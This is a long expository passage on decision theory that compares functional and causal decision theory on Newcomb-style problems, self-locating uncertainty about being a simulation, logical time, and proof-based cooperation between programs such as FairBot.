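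Schwarz describes a case in which the copy is an ancestor. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he is glad to exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. But he cannot affect whether he was born. By treating his father's choice and his own as one decision, he accepts a worse life than a follower of CDT would have, for the sake of a benefit he already has.

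The July 2026 essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over such cases as an impasse between people who want different things from a decision theory. But even someone who accepts all of FDT's surprising advice has to know which systems share a procedure to apply it.

### When two systems run the same procedure

Suppose that Theodora is only similar to Dorothea. One way to allow for this is to let s be Dorothea's credence that they run the same procedure, and c her credence that Theodora will cooperate if they do not. The values are then:

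Cooperate: 3s + (1 − s) × 3c

Defect: 2s + (1 − s) × (2 + 3c)

Cooperating is better if s is above 2/3, whatever c is. This calculation treats similarity as Dorothea's uncertainty about whether the procedures are the same, so it assumes that there is a fact about whether they are. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts that there is such a fact in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Two brothers, or two successive versions of an AI model, reason alike in some ways and differently in others. It is easy to understand a credence that one will cooperate if the other does, but much harder to say what one brother would do if the other's procedure had a different output.

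Many predictors do not run anything like the chooser's procedure. MacAskill imagines one that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that FDT would then no longer recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. He adds that the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the Predictor worked. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept the result. They have a good reason to, because two-boxers do better than one-boxers within every category when a Predictor relies on categories. Neal thinks FDT would likewise let Susan smoke even if the lesion affected her decision rule, since other people who share her rule have no effect on her health.

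However, the chooser may not know which kind of Predictor they face. If a forecast is based on a sample of other people, and some of them reasoned exactly as the chooser does, then the same procedure produced their choices and the chooser's, even though the forecast appears to rest only on correlation.

MacAskill also describes a physical condition that makes people take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a variant, an agent checks people for the condition and fills the boxes of those who will take only one. A defender of FDT would presumably want to take one box in this case. But the agent could be very simple, or barely understand what it was doing, and at some point a tiny change in it would reverse FDT's advice. CDT's advice also changes abruptly, for instance between the Predictor with a hidden camera and the equally accurate one with a morning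 scan. But whether the camera works is an ordinary physical fact, and MacAskill doubts that there is any such fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm.

To show why, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators do the same thing in different notation. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct. If so, whether a Predictor's simulation runs the chooser's algorithm depends on how somebody reads its symbols. If any consistent translation of the symbols were allowed, too many processes would count as running the algorithm. For example, if some process in the US economy happened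 to have the same structure as the chooser's procedure, FDT would require the chooser to imagine the economy changing with the decision.

One reply to Bentham's Bulldog proposes a test that avoids asking what the symbols mean. The calculators share a computation if knowing one output helps someone work out the other, as it does here. The reply then applies the test to twins. One sits in a red room and runs on a program written in an ordinary language. The other sits in a blue room and runs on the same program, written in a language that swaps capital and small letters. Suppose the first program cooperates. The steps that led to this remain valid if we swap "red" and "blue" throughout, so the program would also cooperate in a blue room. Translating the program between the two languages does not change what it does, so the second twin cooperates too. A similar proof shows that if one defects,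 so does the other.

This answers the problem of the two calculators well, because it relies on a proof that holds however anyone reads the display. It works less well for brothers, since there may be no rule that turns one brother's reasoning into the other's. Programs that merely tend to agree would need a looser test, which would also count the kind of correlation that FDT is supposed to ignore.

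### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Even with exact copies, a chooser following FDT must suppose something impossible. Mathematics determines what a fixed procedure outputs for a given input, just as it determines that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", the chooser must still consider what would happen if it output "two boxes". Schwarz, who refereed a version of the paper for a philosophy journal, notes that we have no good model of such suppositions.

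When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the procedure's output were "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty but would also contain a million dollars, because a contradiction implies everything. To prevent this, the chooser would have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, and their credences would no longer obey the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks what else should change under the supposition. If the procedure gave a different answer in one problem, it might give different answers in others, and FDT could then recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

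Schwarz suggests that choosers could instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who takes one box. This is possible, and it would work if the Predictor scanned the chooser or someone copied them, since a different chooser would have led to a different scan or copy. But it would not link two independently built calculators, which FDT is also meant to cover.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula takes the diagram G as given, and they admit that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though assuming this may well lead to a contradiction. Choosers are in a similar position until they know their own output. The comparison is less helpful for someone who has worked out that FDT recommends one box and still needs to say what would have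 happened otherwise.

Defenders also argue that causal theorists have the same problem. One of them replied to Bentham's Bulldog that Pearl's definition of causation is ultimately circular, and that it is equally unclear what makes one causal diagram correct. Causal theorists do disagree about how to evaluate counterfactuals. But Schwarz has pointed out that someone who asks what would happen if they took one box can imagine, without supposing anything impossible, that their decision procedure produced that choice.

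FDT could avoid impossible suppositions by asking only what the chooser would expect on learning their procedure's output. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a form of EDT. If a Predictor looks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that their procedure recommends one box gives the chooser evidence about their genes, which FDT was supposed to ignore. Counting only evidence about other algorithms does not help, because an algorithm might check for the gene.

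*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that are uncertain about both their own policy and their surroundings, and whose beliefs about the two are connected. When such an agent considers cooperating, ordinary Bayesian updating makes it more confident that similar agents will cooperate too. The paper presents this as a way to get the cooperation between copies that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends, without FDT's undefined counterfactuals. The mathematics is better defined, but the agent now judges an action by what it is evidence for, as in evidential decision theory. It therefore needs another way to disregard correlations that come from a common cause, such as a gene or lesion that influences both the choice and the outcome.

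Other recent defences concede more. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that FDT gives the right answers, but leaves the objection about impossible suppositions to people who know that research better. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) accepts that FDT may be poorly defined and sketches a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid the problems MacAskill and Schwarz raised. It also argues that decision theory overlaps with game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in situations that may never arise.

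## Copies treated as separate choosers who do not know which they are

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can take one box without supposing that a calculation came out differently. If the Predictor works by simulating people, someone thinking about the boxes may be either the person or the simulation. The simulation chooses first, and its choice causes the Predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. On this view, the person and the simulation make separate decisions with ordinary effects, and neither knows which decision is theirs. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means knowing what the world is like but not which person in it you are or what time it is.

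### Filling the box by choosing

Several people had this idea independently. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, mentions writing a paper about it twenty years earlier that the journal *Mind* rejected. Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post from November 2005, defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. By this definition, a Predictor that can solve the "you-complete" problem of forecasting someone's choice is running a copy of that person. Choosers cannot prove that they are the original by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same.

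The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* reached the same conclusion independently of the earlier versions. It adds that the Predictor would falsely tell the simulated person that it had already made its forecast. The premises of the two-boxer's argument can all be true if the chooser is the real person, but the first two are false if the chooser is the simulation. In that case, the Predictor has yet to fill the real box and will do so according to the simulation's choice, so the choice affects the contents without acting backwards in time.

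Suppose for now that the simulated person wants the real one to get as much money as possible. The real person's winnings are then:

| | The other takes one box | The other takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser is real and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser is real and takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Chooser is simulated and takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Chooser is simulated and takes both | $0 | $1,000 |

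Whatever the other does, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000 if the chooser is real and gains $1,000,000 if the chooser is simulated. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the causal advantage of taking one box is:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, CDT recommends one box whenever the chooser's credence in being simulated is above 1/1,001, so the credence can be far lower than 1/2.

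Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends one box, but Neal calculates its advantage as R × $999,000, which is almost twice the causal advantage of $499,500 when the Predictor is nearly always right. The causal calculation includes only the effects of one chooser's act, while the evidential one also includes the evidence that the other chooser will probably do the same. If both take one box instead of both taking two, the real person gains $999,000. If R were 0.5, neither choice would be evidence of the other, and the two advantages would be equal.

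In a comment on the forum post, Neal recommends treating the real person and the simulated one as different people who make separate decisions. He points out that uncertainty about one's place in the world is common. Someone may know from family stories that they are descended from a famous person, but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. They can still choose acts by their effects.

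### The absent-minded driver

The same uncertainty can arise without a copy, if someone faces a choice twice and forgets the first time. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein gave the standard example in 1997. A driver's route home has two junctions that look alike, and on reaching one, the driver cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

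The driver can make a plan before setting out. Since the junctions are indistinguishable, the plan has to give the same probability of continuing, p, at both. Its expected payoff is:

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. A driver who always turned off would get 0, and one who always continued would get 1.

At a junction, the driver may want to reconsider. Suppose they treat their decision as affecting only this junction, and expect to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. If this is the first junction, turning off is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1, or 2. If it is the second, turning off is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1. With a credence of 3/5 that this is the first junction, the values are:

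Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Turn off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

The driver has no reason to depart from the plan, because the two values are equal. The credence of 3/5 comes from counting junctions. Over three trips, the driver reaches the first junction three times and the second, on average, twice, so three of every five junctions they reach are first junctions.

A conflict arises if the driver combines the two methods. Suppose they keep the credence of 3/5 but treat the choice of p as settling what they do at both junctions. They would then maximize

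3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest when p is 1/3. A driver who followed this advice would average only 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 they could get by keeping to the plan. The formula counts what happens at the second junction twice, once as a result of continuing at the first and once as something that may be happening now. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued, also in 1997, that a driver at one junction can decide only what to do there. One can therefore choose a single policy for both junctions and ignore the question of where one is, or choose for one junction and use a credence about where one is, but should not do both at once.

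### How likely one is to be simulated

Not everyone would accept the driver's way of counting, and the best-known disagreement about it concerns Sleeping Beauty, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, the experimenters put her back to sleep, make her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

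Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive, including one about betting. Suppose that on every awakening Beauty can accept a bet that pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. With a credence of 1/2 in heads, she expects to lose 50 cents and refuses. With a credence of 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents and accepts. Accepting is the better policy because she wins twice when the coin lands tails, so she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment.

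Cooper and colleagues show how the same disagreement arises with a Predictor that is 75% accurate. The Predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and after tails, it simulates the chooser and acts on the result. Halfers assign credence 1/2 to each side of the coin and divide the half for tails equally between being real and being simulated, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. Thirders think they are equally likely to be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails, so their credence in being simulated is 1/3.

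With the usual prizes, this makes no difference to the choice. The causal advantage of one box is $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders. But suppose the transparent box contains $400,000. One-boxers then average $750,000 and two-boxers $650,000. The causal advantage of one box is:

Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667

Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000

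Only the thirder chooses the act that pays better on average. More generally, a Predictor of this kind achieves accuracy R by simulating the chooser with probability 2R − 1. A thirder who follows CDT takes one box in the original problem whenever R is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold for EDT.

Halfing causes trouble for the driver too. If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, a third of trips include only the first junction and the rest include both. A halfer splits the credence for the longer trips equally between the two junctions, so the credence of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and turning off is worth 4/3, so the driver abandons the plan, drives past both junctions, and gets 1.

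### Why CDT allows the best plan

Generalised Thirding is the general form of the rule that thirders follow. It says that one's credence in being at a position should be the expected number of times someone is at that position, divided by the expected total across all positions. Cooper and colleagues combine this with a version of CDT that looks for ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if someone who expects to follow it everywhere else cannot do better by departing from it here, judged by the effects of acting here.

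Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, when all the copies are exact, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable under Generalised Thirding. The driver's case shows why. For a driver who continues with probability p, the credence of being at the first junction is 1/(1 + p), and the advantage of continuing over turning off works out as:

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The top line is the rate at which the plan's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², rises as p increases. At the best plan this rate is zero, so a driver at a junction sees no advantage in either act. In general, a chooser's local calculation shows whether a small change in the policy would improve it, and no small change can improve the best policy.

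Cooper and colleagues extend the result to others who merely resemble the chooser. In their full example, Dorothea's twin Theodora decides twice, and takes a drug that makes her forget the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, then on each occasion Theodora cooperates with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations of her and one original, and assign a credence of 1/7 to being the original.

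Dorothea's ex ante optimal policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which averages 2.19. This policy is ratifiable, as the theorem guarantees, but so are two others. Always defecting averages 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time averages 1.68, the lowest of any policy. CDT with these credences therefore permits the best policy but does not require her to choose it over the worst.

Simulations cannot reproduce every kind of resemblance exactly. In another version of the example, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating on each occasion is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. A fixed number of simulations can produce only polynomials in p, not a square root. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose "Generalised Generalised Thirding", in which Dorothea considers how every other party's behaviour would change if she changed her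 policy slightly, and gives more credence to being a party whose behaviour would change a lot.

In this version, Dorothea can have a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora on one of her two occasions. Suppose she expects to cooperate. If she is herself, cooperating lowers the payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates. Always cooperating is also the ex ante optimal policy here. Cooper and colleagues prove that their method allows the ex ante optimal policies whenever the dependence is smooth enough to have a rate of change.

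These credences are strange as beliefs about who one is, because many different sets of them work equally well. In the first version, we could imagine that Theodora runs four simulations each time and ignores one. Dorothea's credence in being the original would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would be ratifiable. Nothing about Theodora makes either figure correct. But when the Predictor actually runs a certain number of simulations, there is a fact for the credence to match.

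The method requires the prediction to depend on the chooser's probabilities without sudden jumps. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem has such a jump because the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomizes at all. Some problems with jumps may be harmless, but Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one, CDT cannot permit the only ex ante optimal policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. By "reasonable" they mean that choosers give some credence to being any exact copy of themselves that may exist, expect such a copy's act to follow their choice, and give no credence to positions that certainly never occur. The method also requires copies who randomize to do so independently of one another.

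### Three simulations and a majority

A Predictor that cannot measure or simulate people perfectly might run several simulations with random variations and go by what most of them do. Neal considers the case of three. Suppose that the real person and all three simulations randomize, each taking one box with probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulations take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

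and the real person expects to win 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than the person would get if everyone always took one box. An extra $1,000 once in 6,000 times is worth about 17 cents. The risk that two simulations take both boxes, which would lose the million, costs about half of that.

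The choosers can reach the same answer without knowing who they are. Each has a credence of 1/4 in being real and 3/4 in being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore:

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

This is zero at the same value of p. Choosers slightly more likely than that to take one box would see an advantage in taking both, and choosers slightly less likely would see an advantage in taking one.

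Neal thinks this refutes the idea that real and simulated choosers are the same person and must make the same choice. If all four had to act alike, randomizing would bring $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 otherwise, so always taking one box would be best. Aaronson gets the same formula for a Predictor that fills the box with probability p, and uses it to show that tossing a coin does not avoid the original paradox. The extra eight cents can come only from occasions when the real person takes both boxes and most of the simulations take one.

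The example shows that copies need not perform the same act, but it is less effective against the view that they share a decision, because Neal assumes that all four use the same p. Someone who holds that view can say that the four make one decision about p and then toss separate coins. That decision also leads to 0.99983.

Deciding separately also has a disadvantage in this case. If the other choosers are all certain to take both boxes, no single simulation can change the majority. Taking one box then cannot gain the million and costs $250 on average, so each chooser has a causal reason to take both. The policy of taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, although it leaves the real person with $1,000. This problem doesn't arise with a single simulation, because that simulation's choice always determines what goes into the box.

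### Whether a simulation would be conscious

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Some philosophers think it might instead be a "zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Choosers who are sure that the simulation is a zombie can tell that they are real because they are conscious. Neal thinks they should then treat the simulation like any other statistical method and take both boxes.

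If simulations are not conscious, real choosers can soundly infer from their own consciousness that they are real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. But an accurate simulation would go through the same steps, including the false conclusion that it was conscious and therefore real, and would also take both boxes, so the Predictor would leave the opaque box empty. Whether simulations are conscious therefore affects what choosers can know about themselves, and so what CDT recommends, but not how much each policy pays. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in either case, because it requires only that the chooser and the simulation share a decision procedure.

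It is also unclear how to count conscious beings. Aaronson asks whether trillions of perfect simulated replicas would each have their own awareness or all share one. Neal raises a similar question about an AI system and its duplicate running on two computers in identical surroundings. If they are two beings, perhaps a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors also contains two. If they are one, it is hard to say whether a barely perceptible change in the colours one of them sees would make them two. If the original and the copy shared one mind, the chooser could not ask which of them they were, and a credence of 1/2 in being simulated would have no clear meaning. The chooser would then be making a single decision, which also favours taking one box.

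### Whether a simulation would care about the money

The simulated person never receives any money, and the Predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice. If simulated people cared only about what happened to themselves, they would be indifferent between the two acts. A chooser who knew this would decide as if they were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here, though its author thinks that anyone designing an agent would want it to care about its real counterpart.

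Neal suggested in 2006 that the simulated person might sympathize with the real one, or that both might have intended all along to give the money to charity. Aaronson replied to a reader that the chooser's goal is, by assumption, to maximize what the "you" in the real world earns. In his later paper, Neal doubts that caring only about oneself is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about the person they are now would have no reason to care about their own future either.

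This goes too far. People can care about their future selves because they expect to become them, and the simulated person will never become the real one. But the argument requires only slight concern for the real person. Suppose that a simulated chooser values a dollar for the real person at w times what a real chooser would, where w is a fraction. If the chooser's credence in being simulated is 1/2, taking one box is better whenever w is above 0.001. If the transparent box contained $400,000, w would have to be above 0.4, and the doubt about selfishness would matter much more.

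Someone who knows that a Predictor can simulate people may suspect that there is no real chooser and no money at all. Neal mentions this worry but sets it aside, because both acts would then be equally pointless, so the possibility should not change the decision. The decision depends on how likely the chooser is to be a simulation on which a real person's money depends, compared with being that real person.

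### Whether one could find out

A chooser who knew they were real would have no causal reason to leave the $1,000. Nozick's onlooker, who can see into the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes, seems to offer the chooser this perspective. Neal answers that the onlooker may not exist, since the Predictor may be simulating the chooser without simulating an onlooker. If the onlooker exists and understands the situation, Neal expects them to advise taking only one box.

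A simulation might contain mistakes that someone could notice. Anyone who noticed a mistake should take one box, and anyone who could tell from the lack of mistakes that they were real should take both. But the Predictor would then often be wrong, so a highly accurate Predictor cannot be using such simulations.

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor fills the large one only for people who would take only that box if they saw it full. The Predictor then has to show its simulation a full box, so someone who sees the million may still be the simulation. Given that possibility, CDT recommends leaving the visible $1,000.

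The forum post applies the idea to a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks someone for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays them $1,000,000 only if it forecasts that they would have handed over the $100 after tails. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the request, and does so only after heads, someone who hears the request can't conclude that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring them nothing, because they should have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. The expected gain from paying is then 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $499,950.

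In MacAskill's bomb case, the answer depends on what the chooser already expects to do. Suppose the simulation also saw a bomb in the left box. If the chooser would go right on seeing it, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, so a thirder's credence in being real is 1/2. Going left would then risk death to save $100, so going right is ratifiable. If the chooser would go left on seeing it, the predictor almost never puts a real bomb in the box, so a chooser who sees one is almost certainly simulated, and going left is ratifiable too. MacAskill's objection was about a person who knows the bomb is real, and self-locating uncertainty gives that person no reason to go left.

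### Predictors that do not simulate

The argument is much weaker if nobody runs a simulation. Peter the baker judges customers by their manner and reputation, so once Mary has the bread she can be confident that she is not a simulation he is using to predict her behavior. A chooser whose Predictor uses library records can be just as confident of being real. Neal recommends taking both boxes in such cases, and says that anyone who wants a paradox with near-perfect accuracy should at least hint at how that accuracy could be achieved without simulation or backward causation.

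Cooper and colleagues suggest that a chooser could identify with the prediction even without a simulation. If who one might be depends only on how something behaves, anything certain to match one's choice could count as a copy. Their mathematics does not depend on how the match comes about, so it also applies to a Predictor that only reads DNA. They accept that a follower of CDT who could commit to a policy at any time after birth would still choose two boxes in the DNA case, because the commitment would come too late to affect the genes. Their ex ante optimal policy is evidential, meaning that it counts everything the policy would be evidence for. If the Predictor sorts people by background, identifying with the prediction means supposing that one might be an entry in a table of statistics, even though two-boxers do better than one-boxers with the same background. It is hard to see why a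 causal theorist should accept that identification.

One of Aaronson's readers, Wolfgang, raised a different difficulty. If the argument became famous and convinced people, the Predictor could check whether they knew and accepted it instead of simulating them. Nearly everyone would then find the million in the box, and with no reason left to think they were simulated, they would do better to take both boxes. Aaronson replied only with a joke about how hard it is to stay in the prediction business.

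Wolfgang's objection assumes that choosers know which method the Predictor uses. If they instead have credence c that it simulates them, and otherwise expect their choice to have no effect on the prediction, a thirder's credence in being the simulated copy is c/(1 + c). Taking one box then has the higher causal value whenever c is above 0.001. A causal theorist who is also a thirder should therefore take both boxes only if they are at least 99.9% sure that the Predictor made its prediction without simulating them.

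## Ordering decisions by computation when agents predict each other

If a Predictor fills a box according to a simulation, the simulated choice comes before the filling in both clock time and the order of calculation. These orders can differ in other cases. Demski uses the term "logical time" for an informal ordering in which a decision comes after the calculations it depends on, regardless of clock time.

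In Demski's example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, loses it within a few moves, and decides not to move the bishop. Nobody plays the losing game on a board, but the player's real move depends on its outcome, so the real game is logically later than the imagined one.

On this picture, even a game played only once has earlier rounds, which take place in the players' thinking. A player can think through a simpler version of the game, or the same game between players who have had less time to think, and respond to what happens there. Demski suggests that players in a single prisoner's dilemma could therefore cooperate by playing tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

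### Ordering facts by the length of their proofs

Demski also gives a toy model of logical time, in which a program proves every theorem it can, starting with the shortest proofs. A fact's place in logical time is when the program proves it. If the shortest proof that someone takes one box has 1,000 symbols, and the shortest proof that the Predictor fills the box has 5,000, then the choice comes first in logical time, even if the Predictor filled the box a day earlier.

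The order depends on the axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove what a program will do by following it step by step, but this proof is enormous if the program runs for a trillion steps. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are stronger. They imply, for example, that PA never proves anything false about numbers, and a general fact like this can sometimes allow a short proof instead.

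A Predictor that uses ZFC may therefore have a short proof of what an agent will do, while the agent, using PA, needs a much longer one. By the agent's own measure, the forecast comes first and is out of its control. Someone with stronger axioms can see that the forecast depended on how the agent reasons, and that agents who act as if they control the forecast do better.

In this model, an agent can be later either by searching through longer proofs or by using stronger axioms. Demski thinks the two are roughly equivalent under logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes it as a stock market in sentences. Each sentence has a price, which changes as proofs come in, and no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. The prices eventually predict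 what stronger axioms would prove, so extra computing time can make up for weaker axioms. However, a forecast made before the calculation it concerns always has some chance of being wrong.

### When it pays to be earlier

Predicting someone requires being later than they are in logical time, so two people who try to predict each other are competing to be later. Winning this competition is not always an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

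| | Mary swerves | Mary goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Peter swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Peter goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Mary can predict what Peter will do, and he decides without predicting her. If he is going to go straight, she gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves and he gets 3. Her ability to predict him has therefore helped him. By contrast, the predictor would have won at matching pennies, where Column wins by choosing a different side from Row.

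A car with a brick on the accelerator is earlier in the order of computation than any driver who can see it, because nothing the driver thinks will affect it. But it will also drive straight at another car with a brick on the accelerator. Someone who decides whether to use a brick by predicting whether the other driver will swerve is no longer earlier than that driver, because their decision depends on the prediction.

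### An agent that can simulate its Predictor

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which greater computing power makes the agent poorer. The Predictor cannot simulate the agent, but has a good general understanding of how the agent reasons and how much it can compute. The agent can simulate the Predictor completely.

If the agent runs the simulation and learns the forecast, the opaque box is in effect transparent, so the agent takes both boxes. The Predictor can foresee this from its general understanding and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent unable to run the simulation might have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

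The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, following a model by Vladimir Slepnev. In both, the agent considers the possible winnings from highest to lowest ($1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0). For each amount, it searches for a proof that one of its acts would win it that amount, and it performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

In the version that goes badly, the agent searches PA proofs that are long enough to include a full record of the Predictor's calculation, while the Predictor searches shorter proofs in ZFC.

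1. If the Predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by following the Predictor's calculation. It can then prove that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, so it takes both.
2. If the Predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that taking both brings $1,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it again takes both.
3. Both of these facts have short proofs in ZFC. The Predictor therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque one empty.

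In the successful version, the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limited length, and the Predictor searches for proofs in PA without a limit. The agent has a short proof that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It can therefore prove that taking one box would yield $1,000,000, because the Predictor would find the PA proof and fill the box. If ZFC does not lead to a contradiction, the agent cannot prove that either act would yield $1,001,000. It takes one box, and the Predictor confirms this by following the agent's calculation to the end.

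The agent does well when it can prove that the forecast will match its act without first working out what the forecast is. One commenter on the post points out that the unsuccessful agent cannot prove that the Predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have good reason not to trust the forecast. But the commenter also worries that this agent can prove that one-boxing would bring nothing and cannot prove that it would bring a million. Because the agent does not take one box, ordinary logic makes any statement beginning "if it takes one box" true, and it is an accident of the proof search that the agent proves one of these statements and not the other. Functional decision theory has a similar difficulty with supposing that a calculation came out differently.

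The agent could avoid the loss by not running the simulation, or by taking one box whatever the simulation shows. Either policy would be optimal ex ante against a Predictor this good. But an agent that does not run the simulation cannot find out that its Predictor is incompetent. It also has to do some thinking to recognize which calculations to avoid, and it may learn the prediction in the process.

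### Programs that read each other

Drescher's agent can read the Predictor's program, and the Predictor understands the agent's. Now suppose Dorothea and Theodora each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. As before, each player gets 3 if both programs cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one program defects, its player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

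The simplest program that can cooperate safely is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Researchers described programs of this kind in the 1980s. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no program can get 5 by defecting against a CliqueBot. But a single extra space in one of the programs makes both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) warns that a world of such programs would resemble a war between cliques.

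A program could instead base its choice on what the other does. Suppose Dorothea's program simulates Theodora's and copies its choice, and Theodora's program does the same with Dorothea's. Dorothea's program starts to simulate Theodora's, which starts to simulate Dorothea's, and so on. No simulation can finish until the one inside it has finished, so neither program ever chooses.

Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. If ε is 1%, a chain of simulations is on average about 100 levels deep. The program at the bottom cooperates, the one above it copies this, and so on up to the real programs, so both cooperate. The risk is small, because a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise. Its average of 2 + 3ε is less than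 the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below 1/3.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of simulating that program. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

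When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look like fixed points. Both could cooperate because each has proved that the other will, or both could defect because neither has found a proof. Defection may seem more likely, because each program needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

In fact, they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let φ be any statement about numbers, which can include statements about programs and proofs. If PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ is true", then PA proves φ itself. PA can therefore prove this condition only for statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the condition seems like something PA should be able to prove about every statement. If φ is a contradiction, the theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent,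 which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

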